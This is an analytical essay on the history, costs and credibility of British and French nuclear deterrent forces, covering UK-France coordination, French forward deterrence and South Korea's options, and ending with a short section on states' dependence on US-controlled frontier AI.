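Britain decided to replace its first atomic bomb, Blue Danube, before it had an aircraft that could drop it. The Royal Air Force received the first bomb in November 1953, the government opted for a hydrogen bomb in June 1954, and the first suitable bombers arrived in mid-1955, according to *(Dis)Continuous Deterrence*, a think-tank study of gaps in the British deterrent (Fenwick, 2018).

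Britain's V-bombers (the Valiant, Victor and Vulcan) relied on flying too high for Soviet defences to reach them. But in May 1960 a Soviet missile brought down an American U-2 spy plane, which flew higher still. From 1963 the RAF planned to attack at low level, where radar would detect the bombers later, but flying low could double their fuel consumption and wore out the aircraft. After a main spar failed in August 1964, the RAF grounded its Valiants. The government decided not to pay for repairs, first estimated at £250,000 for only part of the wing on 40 aircraft, and the RAF retired the Valiants in January 1965, at least three years early. The Valiants had also been Britain's only tankers, so until early 1966 crews attacking Moscow would probably not have had enough fuel to return.

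The bombers were also vulnerable on the ground. The radar station at Fylingdales gave between three and eight minutes' warning of a missile attack, and the surest protection was to keep some aircraft in the air. In a trial in July 1962, keeping one Vulcan airborne around the clock took nine to twelve tanker flights a day, and the RAF could not have kept this up beyond the two-week trial.

Britain had hoped to avoid the problem of air defences with Blue Streak, a ballistic missile of its own. Harold Macmillan's government cancelled it in April 1960 because its costs were rising and because it would be an easy target, since it sat at a fixed site and needed fuelling before launch. Britain then turned to Skybolt, an American missile that a bomber could launch about 1,000 nautical miles from its target. The United States cancelled Skybolt in December 1962, partly because it was not accurate enough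 to hit hardened military targets. It was accurate enough to hit cities, Britain's only planned targets, and Washington offered to pay half the development costs. But as McNamara later recalled, no British government could easily have bought a missile that the Americans had rejected on technical grounds.

"Prone to obsolescence" was therefore a fair description of the British force in June 1962. Britain had already given up one missile and was about to lose another, and its bombers would soon have to fly in a way their designers had not intended. The loss of Skybolt is weaker evidence for McNamara's charge, though, because the missile would still have met Britain's needs and McNamara himself cancelled it.

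### Polaris and the Moscow criterion

Polaris solved the problem of vulnerable airfields, and the first submarine began sea trials less than five years after the sales agreement. By 1967, however, the British government knew that the missiles would need improving to get past the defences the Soviet Union was building around Moscow. *Unacceptable Damage* (Ainslie, 2013) recounts this history from Ministry of Defence files. Ainslie campaigned against British nuclear weapons, but he quotes the officials' papers at length.

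In 1962 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee judged that the Soviet Union would find the destruction of twenty major cities unacceptable. It added that losing the five largest, including Moscow, would leave the Soviet Union at an unacceptable disadvantage against the United States. This five-city standard became known as the *Moscow criterion*. At first, one Polaris submarine could meet it comfortably. In 1965 planners expected 13 of the submarine's 16 missiles to work, enough to destroy Moscow, Leningrad and five or six other cities.

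In 1972 officials gave the criterion a different basis. They reasoned that the Soviet Union had shown what it valued most by choosing what to defend, so a force that could penetrate those defences could inflict unacceptable damage. Destroying undefended cities might also be enough, but that would be harder to prove. What Britain needed therefore depended on what the Soviet Union spent on defences. Better defences around Moscow could make the British force inadequate even if it could still kill as many people elsewhere as before.

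By the mid-1970s Britain's Ministry of Defence could no longer guarantee that missiles from a single submarine in the Atlantic would get through to Moscow. In March 1976 Lord Carver, the Chief of the Defence Staff, recommended either firing at Moscow from the Mediterranean or aiming at ten other cities. In June the ministry proposed that five of those cities would be enough. Until 1982 Britain could be sure of inflicting the required damage on Moscow only with two submarines at sea, and it kept plans for attacking other cities when it had one. Michael Quinlan, the official who drafted much of Britain's nuclear policy, accepted this only as a stopgap while the Soviet Union knew that an improved missile was coming.

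Some ministers wondered why the stopgap could not be permanent. In October 1977 Denis Healey, then the finance minister, argued that if Britain did not need to threaten Moscow, it should cancel the improvements to Polaris. David Owen, the foreign secretary, thought the ability to kill a million people was enough. Officials feared that the study of the question would undermine the case for the improvements, so they persuaded the prime minister, James Callaghan, to withhold it from both men for six months.

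In their 1978 study, Duff and Mason concluded that Britain could adequately deter the Soviet Union by threatening command bunkers, four cities including Moscow, ten cities excluding Moscow, or thirty separate targets with one warhead each. They thought the options that included Moscow were more certain to deter, but did not consider Moscow essential. By this standard, Polaris was still useful even though it had become less reliable against Moscow, its preferred target.

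Hermann Bondi, the ministry's chief scientific adviser, had seen in 1971 that how much destruction Britain needed to threaten depended on whom it was trying to protect. He first suggested that threatening to destroy Riga or Odessa might be enough to defend Britain itself. A colleague asked whether he would want to explain to the French a force designed to have a 50 per cent chance of destroying Riga. In his revised paper, Bondi still thought that a severe threat to major cities other than Moscow might protect Britain, but said that a force meant to protect Germany without the Americans had to be "evidently effective against Moscow". This fits the earlier model, in which deterring an attack on a more valuable prize takes a heavier punishment. A force therefore becomes inadequate sooner, and costs more to keep up to date, if it has to protect allies in the way NATO claimed at Ottawa.

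### Chevaline

Britain responded to Moscow's missile defences by fitting its Polaris missiles with a new front end, code-named Chevaline. The original missile released three warheads that fell fairly close together, so one nuclear-armed Soviet interceptor exploding in space might disable all of them. Chevaline carried two warheads with better protection against radiation, and a small manoeuvring craft that spread them out among decoys. In space a light decoy follows the same path as a heavy warhead, which makes it hard for radar to tell them apart. Moscow had 64 interceptors in the 1970s. If 13 missiles each presented ten objects that looked like warheads, the defenders would face 130 targets.

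Chevaline entered service in 1982, about fifteen years after the problem was recognised in 1967, and the programme cost about £1 billion. Governments kept it secret from parliament until Francis Pym disclosed it in January 1980. The last Polaris submarine retired in 1996, so Chevaline was in service for about fourteen years, roughly as long as it had taken to produce.

It is doubtful that deterrence required Chevaline. An official assessment in June 1973 put the chance of getting 12 warheads through Moscow's defences at between 45 and 88 per cent, depending on how pessimistic the assumptions were. Soviet leaders who were sure that Britain would fire would hardly have accepted even a 45 per cent risk of losing their capital. But if they put the chance of Britain firing at only 10 per cent, the combined risk would have been between 4.5 and 8.8 per cent. Better missiles matter more when the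 adversary doubts their owner's will to fire, which gives some justification for Chevaline, though it was very expensive.

### Why one submarine at sea takes four

Since April 1969 Britain has aimed to keep at least one missile submarine on patrol at all times. A submarine cannot stay at sea indefinitely, because its crew needs food and rest and its machinery needs maintenance. While one boat is on patrol, another must prepare to relieve it. Each boat also needs a refit every few years, which can itself take years. Three boats would therefore be just enough if none ever broke down.

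The fourth is insurance against breakdowns. Suppose one boat is always in refit, the navy needs at least two of the others working, and each of these has a 10 per cent chance of being out of action at any given time. A fleet of three would fall short 19 per cent of the time, a fleet of four about 3 per cent and a fleet of five about 0.4 per cent. The navy asked for a fifth Polaris submarine in 1964 but did not get it.

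Small nuclear forces are at a disadvantage because each submarine they keep at sea costs more. The US Navy has 14 missile submarines and can usually keep more than half of them at sea, whereas Britain pays for four and can count on having one at sea. Development costs are also much the same for four boats as for 14. France had the same problem with its frigates. Cutting an order from 17 ships to eight reduced the total cost by only 21 per cent, according to the finance committee of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament.

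Four submarines have not always been enough to ensure continuous deterrence. In the early 1990s *HMS Renown* completed only three more patrols after a five-year refit that had cost £443 million in 2018 prices. Britain was down to two usable submarines, and the navy drew up plans to resupply one in mid-ocean or, in the worst case, to submerge one in a Scottish sea loch and leave it there on alert. Fenwick concludes from this episode and the Valiant decision that governments have been less committed to continuous deterrence than they claimed, because they would not pay to guarantee it.

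The present Vanguard submarines could face the same problem. They were designed to last 25 years, which governments have since extended to about 37. Fenwick calculated in 2018 that Britain might have no more than two working submarines in 2033 and 2034, even if the replacements arrived on time.

### The French route

France paid for more of its force itself. It had to develop its own missiles and submarine reactors and build its own uranium enrichment plant. In the late 1960s, nuclear programmes took about half of its spending on military equipment. By the early 1970s it had bombers, land-based missiles and submarines, a combination known as a *triad*. But it still bought American-built tanker aircraft, which its first nuclear bombers needed to reach the Soviet Union.

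Much of this became unnecessary when the Cold War ended. France closed its land-based missile site in 1996, scrapped its short-range nuclear missiles and reduced its missile submarines from six to four. By 2008 it had cut its warheads to fewer than 300, half its Cold War maximum, according to *La dissuasion nucléaire française*, a public guide from the French Ministry of Armed Forces, updated in June 2026. Britain went further and gave up its last air-launched nuclear bomb in 1998.

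France still has two ways of delivering nuclear weapons, so a fault in its submarines would leave it with one. But it has to deal with ageing materials. Its warheads need tritium, a radioactive gas that decays by half about every 12 years, and France has set up a national programme to produce more. It has dismantled its plants for making weapons uranium and plutonium, so any new warheads will have to use its existing stocks of these metals.

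### How much of Britain's renewal was American

According to Fenwick, Britain has based its warheads on American designs since the two countries resumed nuclear cooperation in 1958. Its choices of missile have also repeatedly followed decisions in Washington. The American cancellation of the Skybolt missile ended Britain's plans for its bombers. In 1981, when President Reagan sped up the US Navy's move from the Trident C4 missile to the more accurate D5, British officials had to choose again. Ainslie found that they picked the D5 mainly to have the same missile as the Americans. They had already seen the US Navy retire Polaris and leave Britain to maintain it alone.

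American help is therefore a large part of why the British force survived obsolescence. Britain's slowest and most troubled renewal was its modification of Polaris, which it did largely by itself. Buying Trident went much better. McNamara could reasonably say that the British force survived because the United States chose to keep it going, beginning with an administration in which he served. The French force is better evidence against him. France accepted secret American advice in the 1970s, but it has renewed its missiles, submarines and warheads several times without buying them from anyone.

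Britain's dependence on the United States complicates the hedging effect, because an American government that had abandoned its allies might also stop maintaining Britain's missiles. The Trident Commission, a cross-party British inquiry, estimated in 2014 that the force would probably last months rather than years if all American cooperation stopped. In *The UK, Nuclear Deterrence and a Changing World*, Bowen and Chapman (2022) ask how far Britain can count on its allies' technical and material support when those allies have resource problems of their own. Such problems could affect Britain even if the United States remained friendly, because the new British submarines share a missile compartment design with a new American class.

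The United States had to replace its nuclear weapons too. It retired its first Polaris missiles within a few years of deploying them and had to adapt its bombers to Soviet air defences. But it had several systems at once, so the failure of one did not endanger the rest. Britain has usually depended on one or two, so it faced a crisis whenever one aged. McNamara was right that small forces tend to go out of date, but wrong to conclude that they could not last. Trident has been in British service since 1994, far longer than Britain relied on the V-bombers alone.

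### What the forces cost now

Britain plans to replace its four Vanguard submarines with four Dreadnought-class submarines from the early 2030s. The UK government's *The UK's nuclear deterrent* (2026), a guide for members of parliament, puts spending on the warhead programme at £15 billion over the current parliament, including work on a replacement warhead called Astraea. In 2010 Britain planned to cut its stockpile to no more than 180 warheads by the mid-2020s. In 2021 it dropped that plan, raised the ceiling from 225 to 260 and stopped publishing the number ready for use.

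British nuclear spending reached £10.9 billion in 2024–25, or 18 per cent of the defence budget. Parliament's spending watchdog expects the share to rise to 20 per cent in 2025–26 and 25 per cent in the following years, according to Traders Union's *UK watchdog criticises defence nuclear spending transparency and investment delays*. The Dreadnought submarine programme accounts for £41 billion, including a £10 billion contingency fund. UK Defence Journal's *Nuclear to take up to quarter of British defence budget* reports that the ministry's representative would not tell MPs how much of the contingency had been used. In July 2026 the government released £8.4 billion for the submarine force, but a ministry spokesperson told Janes (2026) that this was not new money. UK Defence Journal's *MPs press for scrutiny of rising nuclear spending* quotes Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, chair of the committee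 that examines public spending, complaining of a "ratchet effect" in nuclear spending that is both rising and opaque. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the programme is on budget.

France spent nearly €7 billion on nuclear deterrence in 2025, about 13 per cent of its defence budget and 0.2 per cent of its national income. These figures come from the deputy Michel Criaud's written question to the defence minister (Criaud, in *Dissuasion nucléaire*). The 2026 budget set aside €6.1 billion for nuclear equipment alone. Renewal costs come in bursts. In 2025 France committed to €26 billion of future nuclear spending, half of all its equipment commitments that year, mostly because it began building a new class of submarines.

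The supposedly cheaper British force thus seems to cost nearly twice as much as the French one. The comparison is unfair to Britain because its total includes attack submarines that carry no nuclear weapons, and because it is building submarines and rebuilding its factories at the same time. Even so, there is little sign in today's budgets that dependence on America has made Britain's force cheap.

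In his Île Longue speech of March 2026, President Macron ordered an increase in French warheads and said that France would no longer publish their number. The increase was the first since 1992, according to CSIS's *Macron's Île-Longue Speech*. The French Ministry of Armed Forces gives two reasons for it: more complicated threats and expected improvements in missile defences. British planners had the same concern about missile defences in 1972. The ministry also insists that offence will always beat defence, but the order for more warheads suggests that maintaining this advantage costs money.

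### The conventional alternative

McNamara wanted the allies to spend more on conventional forces, and critics of the nuclear budget still argue that this would deter Russia better. Excluding the nuclear force, pensions and intelligence, Britain spends only about 1.7 per cent of its national income on defence, according to Naval Technology's *UK commits further 6bn to Dreadnought*. If the nuclear force takes 18 per cent of the defence budget, moving all that money would increase the rest of the budget by 22 per cent. If it takes 25 per cent, the increase would be a third. Soldiers, air defences and ammunition are also useful against small attacks that nobody would answer with nuclear weapons.

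The nuclear force also tends to keep its funding when money is short. The finance committee of the Assemblée nationale expects that if France could not afford its defence plan, the government would probably spare the nuclear programmes and cut such things as training, infrastructure, drones and ammunition stocks. Such cuts would be a serious problem even for supporters of the French bomb, because French doctrine relies on conventional forces to stop an enemy from seizing territory in steps too small to justify a nuclear reply.

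However, £10.9 billion is only about 3 per cent of what the European allies and Canada spent on defence in 2024. It would usefully add to a large conventional force, but no amount of artillery would let Europe retaliate for a nuclear strike. As in the retaliation model, the choice therefore depends on the American guarantee. The money would do more good in the army unless Moscow doubts the guarantee, in which case spending it on tanks would leave Europe open to nuclear threats that it could not answer.

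Governments must make this choice long before they know which situation they will be in. In 2006 the British government estimated that a new missile submarine would take 17 years from first concept to service. A country that gave up its submarines while the American guarantee looked sound would need about that long to replace them.

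## Coordinating independent forces: the British and French arrangements in Europe

Britain and France continue to fund their own nuclear forces, and since July 2025 they have been trying to coordinate them. Each could benefit from the other's help, but a second decision centre adds to deterrence only if it might fire when other governments hold back. If London and Paris coordinated so closely that they always reached the same decision, Moscow would have one fewer government to predict.

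### Who can order what

Britain assigns its submarines to NATO and sits on the Nuclear Planning Group, the committee in which allies have agreed on NATO's nuclear policies and plans since 1966. Neither commitment allows NATO to fire a British missile. In *Lancaster House 2.0*, a written statement to parliament, the defence secretary John Healey (2025) said that only the prime minister could authorise the use of British nuclear weapons.

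France rejoined NATO's military command in 2009 but is the only ally outside the Nuclear Planning Group. Its president alone decides whether to use French nuclear weapons, and NATO does not plan their use. French doctrine also includes a single, non-repeatable nuclear warning shot to show that France's vital interests are at stake.

Britain and France have promised their allies different things. In Hoell's view, Britain already extends nuclear deterrence to all of NATO because it assigns its force to the alliance. France has never said outright that it would use nuclear weapons to defend an ally. In 1994 President François Mitterrand said that French nuclear weapons were not at the disposal of others, whereas Macron says that France's vital interests have a European dimension. The French research institute Ifri (2026) traces this idea to the 1972 defence white paper.

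### The Northwood Declaration

Macron and Keir Starmer, then the British prime minister, agreed on the *Northwood Declaration* (UK government, 2025) at a summit in July 2025. It repeats a 1995 statement by the two countries that they cannot imagine a threat to the vital interests of one that would not also threaten the other's. It adds that the two governments can coordinate their nuclear forces while keeping them independent, and that both would respond to any extreme threat to Europe.

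The second point commits them to less than it appears to. As Hoell points out, the declaration does not say that the response would be nuclear, so sending troops or aircraft would satisfy it. It also does not define an extreme threat or make clear whether "Europe" includes Ukraine. This vagueness makes it harder for Russia to judge how much aggression is safe, but it also leaves Britain and France free to do very little.

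John Healey went further in his statement, saying that an adversary could face the "combined strength" of both nuclear forces and that the two countries would improve their ability to make "joint decisions if needed". Joint decision-making is the part of the arrangement that could turn two decision centres into one. However, joint decisions are not necessarily binding, and Healey insisted in the same statement that the British force remained fully independent.

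The declaration also set up a Nuclear Steering Group, led by the French presidency and Britain's Cabinet Office. It coordinates policy, capabilities and operations but cannot order a strike. According to the UK government's *New UK-France Nuclear Steering Group Meets to Advance Cooperation Under Northwood Declaration* (2025), the group first met in Paris on 10 December 2025. British officials then watched Operation Poker, a French rehearsal of a nuclear air raid that no foreign officials had seen before.

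Ten months later the Royal Air Force took part in a French nuclear exercise for the first time. During Exercise Rummy on 20 and 21 October 2026, British Typhoon fighters escorted French Rafales on a simulated nuclear strike over the Mediterranean, flown without nuclear weapons, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK-France deepen nuclear defence ties in first joint exercise* (2026). Ruitenberg quotes an analyst who called this a "revolution" for a French force that had operated alone since the 1960s (*France, UK carry out joint airborne nuclear-strike exercise for first time*, 2026).

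British fighters could help French aircraft reach their targets by escorting them, and this gives Britain no say over whether France strikes as long as France can manage without the escort. If French planners came to rely on it, a British prime minister could stop a French raid by keeping the fighters on the ground. Such help can therefore reduce independence even if the rules for ordering a strike stay the same.

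### What France offers its neighbours

Macron announced *forward deterrence* in his speech at Île Longue on 2 March 2026. *Sovereign, yet forward-oriented towards Europe* (2026), an analysis by the Warsaw research centre OSW, explains that allies would join French nuclear exercises and that aircraft from France's strategic forces would fly over allied territory and deploy there temporarily. It lists Germany, Poland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Denmark, Greece and Sweden as possible hosts for the aircraft.

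By late October Norway and Finland had joined, and there were ten partners, including Britain. Meduza's *France and 10 European countries plan to deploy nuclear-capable French jets* (2026), a summary of a Wall Street Journal report, adds that the participants want a joint system for early warning and intelligence sharing. Italy declined to take part, and the three Baltic states, which are the most exposed to Russia, are also outside the project.

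France has begun putting the plan into practice:

- By July a nuclear-capable Rafale had stayed temporarily at the Nörvenich air base near Cologne, as Höller reported in *Backed by France, Macron sees Germany as nuclear-deterrence ‘vanguard’ in Europe* (2026).
- On 14 October a French-Dutch nuclear steering group held its first meeting in Paris, according to the Élysée's *La France et les Pays-Bas ont tenu leur première réunion* (2026), a notice from the French presidency.
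- From 16 to 18 November French Rafales and a tanker aircraft trained with Swedish Gripen fighters in northern Sweden. The Swedish Armed Forces' *Excalibur* describes this as the two countries' first exercise under forward deterrence and says that it did not involve nuclear weapons.
- On 3 December France and Denmark issued a statement on closer cooperation, the Élysée's *Déclaration conjointe sur le renforcement de la coopération franco-danoise* (2026).

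France is not sharing control of its weapons or the decision to fire them. A minister from one partner country told the Journal that France would let its partners take part "as much as the Americans" do, but in one respect they get a smaller role than under NATO's nuclear sharing. The United States stores bombs in several European countries whose own pilots would drop them, so those governments can refuse to carry out a strike, whereas a government that hosts French Rafales can only refuse to host them.

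### The case for the arrangements

French officials argue that French nuclear protection could be more believable than America's because France's neighbours matter far more to Paris than to Washington. The argument is plausible for Germany and Belgium, since an invading army that reached them would be close to France. It is weaker for Finland, which is farther from France, though still nearer to Paris than to Washington.

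Forward deterrence may also make the French air force harder to destroy. Suppose France kept its nuclear aircraft at three bases, and an attacker had a 90 per cent chance of destroying those at each base, independently of the others. The attacker would have a 73 per cent chance of destroying them all. If France spread the aircraft over six bases, that chance would fall to 53 per cent.

Another aim is to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, according to Chatham House's *Macron’s nuclear weapons offer to Europe* (2026). If a French guarantee keeps Germany and Poland from building their own nuclear weapons, it answers McNamara's charge about proliferation, at least within Europe.

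How much Britain and France gain from coordinating their nuclear forces depends on what they coordinate. In *Northwood Declaration*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Astrid Chevreuil and Jonathan Burchell suggest that each navy could escort the other's missile submarines as they leave for patrol and watch for Russian vessels trying to follow them. The submarines would be more likely to survive, and neither government would gain a say in whether the other fires its missiles.

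Joint decisions are riskier because they can weaken deterrence. In the earlier example of a doubted guarantor, two allies each had an independent 10 per cent chance of retaliating without the United States. The chance that at least one would retaliate was 19 per cent, and deterrence required about 11 per cent. If a strike needed both governments to agree, and each still judged independently, the chance would fall to 1 per cent. If they always reached the same decision, it would be 10 per cent, still slightly too low to deter the attack.

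To match two independent governments, a joint decision would therefore have to be almost twice as likely to lead to a strike as either country's decision alone. It might be, because a prime minister might be readier to fire if France shared the danger of retaliation, and a strike by both forces would do more damage. But the two governments could also talk each other out of a strike, and they would have many good reasons to wait.

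### Conflicting signals and empty aircraft

Suppose that Russian troops have seized part of Estonia, NATO is fighting to take it back, and Washington is assuring Moscow that the war can stay conventional. If France then sent Rafales to Poland or fired its warning shot, Russian leaders would have to decide which ally to believe. McNamara feared this loss of control, but here France could cause it with a signal, well before attacking a city.

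CSIS's *The Archipelago and the Umbrella* (by Chevreuil and Jim Stokes, NATO's former director of nuclear policy) calls uncoordinated signalling the biggest risk of the French plan. In October, France was holding separate talks with each of its ten partners, and officials needed frequent calls to keep one another informed. This arrangement may be tolerable in peacetime but would be too slow in a crisis.

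Chevreuil and Stokes propose that France negotiate access to bases and crisis procedures in advance, open lines of communication between its strategic air forces and NATO's commands, and regularly brief NATO's council on its nuclear talks. These steps would leave the French president free to act alone. They would not remove the problem completely, because a second centre's usefulness depends on a president who might still fire. The proposals could also help Moscow portray the French force as part of an American-led bloc, as the Russian Foreign Ministry already does.

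The dispersal of aircraft may also look like a bluff. A Rafale sent to Sweden without a nuclear missile cannot carry out a nuclear strike from there. Russian planners could conclude that the deployment was for show, and might even attack to test France's commitment. The calculation about six bases has the same weakness, because an attacker who destroyed the missiles in France could ignore the aircraft abroad that had no nuclear missiles. Dispersal is useful for fighting only if the missiles would follow in a crisis. Finland has said it does not plan to host nuclear weapons in peacetime, which leaves open what it would accept in a war.

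Hosts take on some risk in either case because their airfields become more attractive targets. Small, remote airfields also offer less protection and fewer spare parts than a main base. Swedish and Polish airfields would already be targets in a war between NATO and Russia, so the extra danger is probably greatest early in a crisis, when Russia might still be choosing whom to attack.

### Forces designed for an American backstop

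Britain and France sized their forces on the assumption that American forces would support them. British officials planned for acting alone, but Hoell notes that they also knew a much larger American arsenal backed them. Guy Méry, who headed the French armed forces in the 1970s, thought French doctrine was credible only as part of a wider NATO front. The United States provided the alliance's counterforce weapons, so France did not need its own.

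A force aimed at cities and centres of government leaves its owner with few good responses to a small nuclear attack. If Russia exploded one weapon over a Polish air base, a British prime minister would have to choose between doing nothing and launching a strike that might lead Russia to destroy London. France could at least respond with an air-launched missile. The French analyst Corentin Brustlein, whom Hoell cites, thinks Britain and France would both need some counterforce capability if America withdrew. But the extra warheads Macron has ordered would not by themselves provide the intelligence needed to find mobile launchers.

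Hoell also asks how much damage France would have to threaten to protect Germany. On one historical reading of French doctrine, France had to be able to kill as many people as it would lose. Applied to France and Germany together, this rule would require 152 million Russian deaths, a figure Hoell offers only as an illustration. The figure is a poor guide to the size of the force France would need, because it exceeds Russia's population of less than 150 million. The more usual form of proportional deterrence would also require a larger threat to protect both countries, but it would not set that threat by matching deaths.

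It is harder to say what Russia would find unacceptable. Hoell observes that Russia has tolerated very heavy casualties in Ukraine, and suggests that the threat of destroying its cities might deter it less than Western planners assume. The comparison is doubtful because Russia took those losses over several years while its leaders remained safe, whereas a nuclear strike on Moscow could kill them within minutes.

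### The 2027 election

France elects a new president in April 2027, and Macron cannot stand again. Forward deterrence depends on presidential decisions, so his successor could stop sending aircraft abroad. The Rassemblement National, a nationalist party with a plausible chance of winning, has proposed a constitutional ban on sharing French nuclear forces with other countries. Hoell thinks a president from the party could undo Macron's commitments before they become established. He adds that mainstream leaders can also reverse commitments, as de Gaulle did when he withdrew France from NATO's military command in 1966.

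In *Macron's Nuclear Gamble* (2026), Amélie Jaques-Apke and Lily Wojtowicz describe Macron's policy as a race to build something before French politics can tear it down. The policy has produced exercises, declarations and steering groups, all of which a new government could quietly let lapse. Treaties and permanent deployments would last longer, but a treaty that bound the next president might also limit the freedom of decision that France has protected since de Gaulle.

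The objection applies to the American guarantee as well. Allies worry about Washington because one election can change its policy, and a French promise gives them a second guarantee. If each country had a 30 per cent chance of abandoning them over some period, and the two risks were independent, the chance of losing both guarantees would be 9 per cent. The real risk is probably higher, because the same political mood could bring nationalists to power in both countries.

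If France reversed its policy, it would still be an independent decision centre. It would keep its weapons and might still use them to protect itself, roughly as Gallois expected, but Poland and Germany would lose the most.

### Britain's F-35As

Britain is also moving closer to the United States. It plans to buy 12 F-35A aircraft and join NATO's nuclear mission, in which allied pilots train to drop American B61 bombs. The United States keeps custody of the bombs, and a strike would need authorisation from both the president and the prime minister. Neither country could launch such a strike alone, much as neither could fire the Thor missiles of 1962 without the other.

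The F-35As would give Britain a way to signal in a crisis without using a submarine, for the first time since 1998. They would also give Britain a veto over some American weapons. But if the president held back, the bombs would stay in storage. In the retaliation model, the purchase does not raise *c*, the chance that an ally fires after the United States has declined to, so it does not strengthen the British decision centre. It could still strengthen the guarantee by offering the president a smaller option, which would make American retaliation more likely.

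Some experts doubt that the American bomb is much use. Meduza reports the view that a French cruise missile would do better against modern Russian air defences than a bomb whose design dates from the 1960s. The comparison slightly understates the bomb's chances, because the United States has modernised it and the F-35A is much harder to detect on radar than older aircraft. Still, an F-35A pilot must fly much closer to the target to drop the bomb than a Rafale pilot must to launch a missile.

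Britain could instead develop an air-launched weapon with France. In CSIS's article on Northwood, Chevreuil and Burchell say that the F-35A purchase does not rule this out, though the two countries' warhead laboratories would need to work more closely together and perhaps design a warhead without American parts. Unlike the F-35A, such a weapon would add to *c*. It would also cost far more and take much longer, and Britain could not easily separate American components from its own in existing designs. For now, British policy is to strengthen ties with both the United States and France.

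### If the American guarantee disappeared

Hoell considers which of the four effects of a second centre would survive an American withdrawal. The complication effect mostly would, because an attacker would still face nuclear risks it could not calculate. Choosing different targets from the Americans would lose its point if there were no American targets to differ from. Hedging would no longer be insurance, because the event Britain and France had insured against would have happened.

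Hoell worries mainly that the survivability effect would reverse and make small arsenals tempting targets. The earlier inequality suggests that this is too pessimistic about submarines on patrol, but French aircraft and submarines in port are much more exposed. Russia could reduce the damage it would suffer later by destroying them first, even if it could not avoid retaliation altogether. Of the arrangements, protecting submarines and, if the missiles move too, dispersing aircraft seem most likely to reduce that temptation.

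Several proposals would replace or supplement the American guarantee with a larger European one. In 2023 four former officials and politicians proposed a British, French and German nuclear umbrella alongside the American one, all under NATO's supreme commander. That would meet McNamara's demand for central control, but if the commander really controlled the weapons, it would also remove the independence that is supposed to worry Moscow. A single European force would have a related problem, since without a federal government somebody would still have to decide who could order its use.

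Hoell prefers agreements among a few neighbours. Under such an agreement, British and French submarines could threaten cities, French aircraft could give a warning, and weapons based in Germany could attack military targets. Together, the countries would have more options than any of them has alone. But specialising would leave each country less able to act without the others. A British government that relied on Germany for limited strikes could respond alone only with its submarines, and Russia might expect it to hesitate to use them. Germany would also have to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty or renegotiate its obligations.

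### South Korea and the case for new centres

Britain and France already have nuclear weapons, so the evidence about them may not apply to a country that would have to start from nothing. South Korea is the clearest test. In 2017 North Korea first tested missiles that might reach the American mainland, and South Koreans have since shared de Gaulle's doubts about American protection. In January 2023 President Yoon Suk Yeol said that his country might build its own bomb if the threat grew. Three months later he reaffirmed South Korea's commitment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the United States agreed to consult it more closely on nuclear planning. Building a South Korean bomb remains popular with the country's voters.

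South Korea can make a stronger case than France that its nuclear threat would be credible. Its weapons would protect its own territory, and Seoul is only about 50 kilometres from the border, so North Korea could easily believe that South Korea would use them after a nuclear attack. If American retaliation had a 10 per cent chance and South Korean retaliation an independent 50 per cent chance, the probability of at least one would be 55 per cent. In the European example, Britain and France together raised the figure only to 27 per cent. These probabilities are assumed, but the gap reflects a real difference between defending one's own country and defending an ally such as Poland.

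The dangers are also greater, starting while the weapons are being built. South Korea already has conventionally armed ballistic missiles and submarines that can launch them, but it lacks plants for making weapons-grade uranium or separating plutonium. International inspectors monitor its nuclear material, so it could hardly build a bomb unnoticed, and it would have to give three months' notice before leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Betts's warning that a local enemy might attack before the weapons were ready applies especially to South Korea.

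Until its first warhead was ready, South Korea would have no nuclear force that could survive and retaliate, so it would depend on American protection while building a substitute for it. Britain and France were in the same position, but Washington kept protecting them despite its objections. In the 1970s, South Korea abandoned a secret weapons programme under heavy American pressure. If Washington responded to a new programme by reducing its guarantee, attacking would become less risky for North Korea while South Korea still had no nuclear force of its own.

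North Korea would still have strong reasons not to attack a laboratory or reactor in peacetime. It would be starting a war with a stronger conventional army, and probably with the American troops stationed in the South, to prevent a danger that might never materialise. The risk would be much higher in a crisis that had begun for some other reason. South Korea already plans to destroy North Korean missiles before launch if an attack seems imminent, and a North Korean law of 2022 provides for an automatic nuclear strike if its command system comes under attack. Adding a few vulnerable South Korean warheads would give both sides another reason to strike first. Putting the warheads on submarines would help, though South Korea's are diesel-electric and cannot stay submerged as long as British or French ones.

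A South Korean bomb could also lead other countries to arm. Japan has tonnes of separated plutonium and many of the same worries about American protection. In his preface to Hoell's study, Roberts considers it "highly debatable" whether one or a few allies could get nuclear weapons without causing wider proliferation. Hoell suggests that South Korea and Japan could make up for their small arsenals by dividing targets, with South Korean missiles aimed at North Korean forces and Japanese submarines threatening Chinese forces. This would require Japan to get nuclear weapons too, and China would probably respond to both arsenals.

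French protection is at least a possible alternative to a German or Polish bomb. South Korea has no nuclear-armed ally nearby that could offer similar protection, so its choice is closer to relying on the United States or building its own bomb. Its argument for a bomb would be strongest after a sudden American withdrawal, but it would then have to build one without an ally's nuclear protection.

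## What the argument implies for independent AI decision centres

Many governments that have never wanted nuclear weapons now depend on the United States for the most capable artificial intelligence. An *AI decision centre* is a state or bloc that can build, run and make decisions about such AI without another state's consent. At present only the United States and China come close. A 2025 collection of essays from CSIS addresses the separate question of whether AI should help run nuclear forces.

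The American AI decision centre is less centralised than its nuclear counterpart. The president alone can order a nuclear strike, while private companies decide which AI models to train. In September 2026, President Trump and six of these companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The US government has had much more direct power over who may use the finished models.

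### Eighteen days without Mythos

On 2 June 2026 the American company Anthropic gave NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency access to Claude Mythos 5, a model that can find and exploit flaws in software. Ten days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreigner use Mythos or a related model, Fable. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the order even covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the shutdown the next day. The shutdown lasted 18 days, according to The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO’s Ankara summit*.

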